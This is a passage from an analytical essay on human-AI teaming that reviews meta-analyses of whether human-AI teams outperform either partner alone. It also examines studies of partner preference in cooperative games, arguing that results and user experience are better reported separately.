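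The AI helped people more with the reviews than with the birds. But it judged the reviews more accurately by itself than people did with its help.

A partner that is worse on average can still help if it makes its mistakes on different items. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27), so a team that always knew whom to believe could have scored that instead of 69%. For the birds, the same calculation gives 95%, and the team came fairly close. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* similarly makes calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) a requirement for complementarity.

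In a shared kitchen, "the AI alone" could mean one AI cook or two. In Forced Coordination a single cook can't make a soup, so any team that serves even one soup beats either partner working alone. Two AI cooks are a much tougher comparison. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) requires that neither a human team nor an AI team be able to do better than the mixed team. By that standard, the mixed teams in McDonald and Gonzalez's 2026 software demonstration were not complementary, because two copies of the agent delivered more dishes than a person and an agent did.

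### Most teams fall short

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team's average was 2.3 points lower.

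On average, human-AI teams did better than the human alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results differed greatly between experiments.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two (g) |
| --- | --- |
| The human was better alone | 0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People chose among given options | −0.27 |
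| People created something, such as a text or an image | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Human and AI had separate subtasks from the start | 0.22 (not significant) |

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer meta-analysis from the same research group, updates automatically and includes many more comparisons. Its average for augmentation is 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 of those also tested the AI alone, and their average synergy is −0.35. The two analyses' confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so teams haven't clearly got worse, but there is also no sign that newer AI systems have closed the gap.

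We can learn little from these averages about working beside an agent. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. Two cooks sharing a kitchen, by contrast, both act all the time. The most similar experiments were those with separate subtasks, and there were only three of them.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. When people got explanations from the AI without such feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31). When they got both, it was positive (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range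 includes zero.

None of those studies varied the feedback within one experiment, so something else about them may explain the difference. If feedback matters, the averages are probably too pessimistic for shared games, where players see at once whether a soup was delivered. Still, players can't tell from a team score which of the two cooks was responsible for a bad round.

Gonzalez and colleagues try to explain when teams succeed. They divide a team's work into reasoning, memory, attention, and the coordination that connects them, and look for complementary strengths in each. For attention, an AI can scan large streams of data without tiring, while people are better at interpreting unusual cases. They advise dividing roles accordingly. In loan approvals, for instance, the AI would score risks, and a loan officer would decide borderline cases and explain decisions to applicants.

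This is useful as a checklist for designers, but the evidence behind it is uneven. Gonzalez and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis for the claim that the largest gains come in complex, uncertain tasks, and they count classification and diagnosis among the most promising. Yet in that meta-analysis, tasks where people choose among given options, such as classification, showed losses on average.

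They also want researchers to measure the quality of collaboration and the balance of workload as well as accuracy. Others have made similar requests. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) asks for reports on whether performance stays stable when a system changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, notes that most measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients. But these are mostly requests for better measures of results. Even Gonzalez and colleagues define complementarity by outcomes, although Cleotilde Gonzalez and another researcher had proposed the wider sense a year earlier.

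### The argument for counting experience

If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can do better simply by always following its advice. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar ask why such a person should be involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside. McDonald and Gonzalez have an answer, which is that the person may want to be. On their definition, complementarity emerges when "subjective preferences are met alongside objective performance" and people have a better experience than they could have had without AI. Their reasoning comes to this:

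1. People take part in a task for more than its result.
2. Control over an AI partner improves their experience even when the score stays the same.
3. Complementarity should therefore count experience as well as results.

The claim about motives is obviously true of games, but it's less important in a hospital, where the result matters mainly to the patient. McDonald and Gonzalez seem aware of this, because they suggest that people may join teams to satisfy their own preferences "particularly in low-stakes settings". The weak link between scores and teamwork ratings in the 2025 Hanabi study is also some evidence that people look beyond the score when they judge a partner.

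The claim about control rests on the second experiment, where people enjoyed the controllable partner more at equal scores. They may have enjoyed having better settings than the random ones, rather than the control itself, but that hardly matters here because the argument depends only on some improvement in experience that the score doesn't capture.

The argument is weakest at its conclusion, because you could accept both premises and still reserve the word "complementarity" for results, reporting enjoyment separately, just as researchers do with costs. To reach the conclusion, McDonald and Gonzalez need to add that designers build partners that score well on the measure, and that a measure of results alone will give high scores to partners nobody wants to work with. Their experiments don't test this, but another group has built such a partner.

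### A high-scoring partner that people avoided

Mayer and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), designed a game in which targets worth up to 15 points drift across a circular arena. You click on a target and your avatar travels to intercept it. An AI partner goes after the same targets, and each target disappears once either of you catches it. The aim is a high team score, though the screen also shows each player's own score.

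The researchers analysed data from 287 participants, each of whom played with two of five partners. Participants played two three-minute rounds with each partner, one with at most 5 targets on the screen and one with at most 15. After the rounds at each density, they said which partner they preferred. All five partners planned up to three catches ahead and followed fixed rules.

| Partner | What it does | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
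| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | Goes for the best targets, whatever you are doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the target you clicked and any on your way to it | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Does the same, and stays in the half of the arena away from you | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Does the same as Omit, but waits between catches for about as long as you do | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Does the same as Omit, but takes the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

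Each percentage is a share of all the pairings in which that partner appeared. Because the Ignorant partner lost so often, the other four average about 57% rather than 50%.

With few targets, teams with the Ignorant partner scored highest, closely followed by teams with Omit. A designer who looked only at these scores would have picked Ignorant, the partner that people chose least. With many targets, Omit teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. So leaving people's targets alone lowered the team's score little or not at all, and it made the partner about three times as popular.

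This doesn't hold for every considerate partner. Mayer and colleagues recommend only Ignorant and Omit when the team's score has priority, which implies that teams with the other three scored somewhat lower.

Unpredictability doesn't explain why people disliked the Ignorant partner. They rated it lower on most questions, but they reported understanding all five partners' intentions about equally well. Mayer and colleagues had also made every partner fairly steady, because people in pilot tests had found more changeable ones erratic. Each partner changed its plan only for a new one worth at least 20% more. The Ignorant partner was easy enough to read because it headed straight for the best target.

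### Fair shares or falling behind

Mayer and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry-type model to differences between the two partners in each pairing to find out what drove people's choices. People tended to choose the partner whose score was closer to their own. When there were few targets, they also avoided partners that "stole" by catching targets the person had already marked. Neither the person's score nor the AI's clearly predicted the choice.

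Mayer and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that performance doesn't drive preferences. They report Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour including a predictor over leaving it out. By their own rule, a value above 3 is evidence for an effect and a value below one third is evidence against it. The four values for the scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4, so they provide almost no evidence either way.

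The model can't easily separate a dislike of inequality from a wish for more points for yourself and fewer for the AI, because the two look the same in the data when the AI is ahead. Inequality is the gap between the two scores, so it then equals the AI's score minus the person's. Only rounds in which the person was ahead can separate the two motives, and people minded the gap less in those rounds. Some of what looks like a taste for fairness may therefore be a dislike of losing to the AI.

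The measured features of play predicted 62% of choices correctly, while the questionnaire predicted 81% to 84%. This gap is weaker support for measuring experience than it looks, because participants filled in the questionnaire just before choosing, and it asked whether the bot was fun to play with. Someone who has just called one bot more fun will naturally pick it, so the questionnaire and the choice partly measure the same opinion.

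Payment may matter too. Participants got $5 for taking part, and Mayer and colleagues mention no bonus for points. If money had been at stake, as in the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, people might have forgiven the Ignorant partner more easily.

### Warm partners and the option of none

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) raises a similar question in a setting where partners can lower each other's scores. People played Coins, a game with coins in two colours, one for each player. In the original version, you earn a point for any coin you collect, but if it is in the other player's colour, they lose two. You can always gain a point by taking one of their coins, but you both do better if neither of you takes the other's.

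The researchers trained selfish agents on their own reward alone, and prosocial agents on both their own reward and the other player's. They also made a clumsy version of each by interfering with half its moves. As intended, people found the prosocial agents warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents without interference more competent than the clumsy ones.

Participants' preferences depended far more on a partner's warmth than on its competence. When they compared two partners, each extra point of warmth on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of preferring a partner, while each extra point of competence lowered those odds by about a fifth. In the last of the three studies, 301 people could choose to play the next round alone. Each extra point of warmth again roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, and competence made no detectable difference.

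Participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one, but this doesn't show that people like incompetent partners. A selfish agent that plays well takes more of your coins than a clumsy one. In the cooking game, both players get the same reward, so a skilled partner can't gain at your expense.

Warmth and competence still predicted preferences after the researchers controlled for the score. This supports the claim that people want more than points, but the score from one minute of play depends a lot on where the coins happen to fall. You can easily see whether your partner leaves your coins alone, and that may predict your next score better than your last score does. In the version used for the final study, you also earned two points for every coin your partner took in its own colour. A person who cared only about money would therefore have had good reason to stay with a warm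 partner.

McDonald and Gonzalez's wider definition requires an experience better than would be possible without AI. This study tests that directly, because people could choose to play alone instead of with the AI partner. McDonald and Gonzalez could have included a similar test by adding "cook alone" to the list of choices in their tenth round.

### A happy team that scores less

The obvious objection to the wider sense is that a team could count as complementary even when the AI would have done better alone. Suppose the AI alone delivers 8 dishes, the person alone delivers 4, and together they deliver 6 and the person greatly enjoys it. In the usual sense, the team is not complementary, because it delivers 2 fewer dishes than the AI alone.

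Whether the wider definition would accept this team depends on what "alongside" means. If it means that the team must outperform each partner working alone and also satisfy the person, the wider definition is harder to meet than the usual one, and this team fails. But McDonald and Gonzalez wrote the definition for settings where teams that include people do worse than teams made up only of AI agents, and where people take part because they want to. The strict reading would exclude those settings, so they probably mean a looser one, in which the team doesn't have to outperform both partners.

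Their experiments also tested neither sense. Nobody cooked alone and no agent cooked without a person, so we can't calculate T − max(H, A), and we can't compare people's enjoyment with what it would have been without an AI. The experiments compare one AI partner with another. (Mayer and colleagues have the same gap. They call the Omit team's good score early evidence of complementarity, but they had no solo rounds either.)

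The best reply to the objection is that a comparison is only useful if it's with something you might actually do instead. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, it makes sense to ask only whether the AI improves on the human alone. A person's wish to do the task can also rule it out. If you have sat down to play a game, watching an AI play it for you isn't a serious alternative, even if it makes more soups. The useful comparison is then with playing alone or with another partner.

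This works for games, hobbies and perhaps cooking dinner at home. It doesn't work when somebody else depends on the result, because a patient gains nothing from a radiologist enjoying the work. Mayer and colleagues point out that people may not adopt a partner they dislike, so experience could matter even there. But we can account for that without a new definition, by measuring results over a longer period and including the results of systems that people have stopped using.

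Reporting separate figures for results and experience would keep what is right in the proposal. Anyone would agree that a partner is better if it improves one without harming the other. With many targets, Omit improved on Ignorant in this way, and so did the controllable partner on the hidden one, if we take the adjustment for score at face value. When the two figures conflict, a single label hides the conflict, and someone still has to decide how many dishes a more enjoyable round is worth. McDonald and Gonzalez identify a research gap on how much performance people will give up for a better experience.

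### When the preferred partner costs points

People in these studies seem to want a partner that doesn't interfere with a job they have started and leaves them a decent share of the work. One participant praised a bot that "seemed to just let me get any of the targets that I wanted". In the cooking game, many people chose split settings, which also fit this preference because those settings leave one job mostly to the person.

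Whether that lowers the team's score depends on what else the AI could be doing. Suppose you are heading for a target worth 10 points and have a 70% chance of catching it, while the AI would have a 95% chance. The AI would also have a 95% chance of catching another target nearby, but you would have only a 30% chance if you had to turn round and start again.

| The other target is worth | The AI leaves yours and takes the other | The AI takes yours and you turn round |
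| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 7 + 5.7 = 12.7 | 9.5 + 1.8 = 11.3 |
| 1 point | 7 + 0.95 = 7.95 | 9.5 + 0.3 = 9.8 |

The considerate partner earns the team more when there is other good work to do, because nobody wastes a journey, but otherwise the AI's greater skill goes unused. The invented numbers match the pattern in the experiment, where the Ignorant partner had a small advantage with few targets and lost it with many. This is only a plausible explanation, though, because the differences in the experiment were small.

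A partner can also be too considerate. The Bottom-Feeder was the favourite when targets were scarce, because it collected the ones the person wouldn't have bothered with. When targets were plentiful, it spent its time on nearly worthless ones while better ones drifted off the screen. Its share of choices fell from 67% to 44%, and people rated it the least competent partner. So people do notice waste, even if they don't simply pick the partner with the best score.

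Partners who keep out of each other's way can lose more in tasks that reward close cooperation. In the kitchen that Paleja and colleagues designed, a person who asks for a partner that stays on its own side could give up about a quarter of what two scripted cooks scored by sharing ingredients, perhaps without finding out. In Mayer and colleagues' game, each player catches targets alone, so working closely together brings no comparable reward. Their result that a considerate partner barely lowers the team's performance may not carry over to a task where the best plan has the partners constantly handing things to each other.
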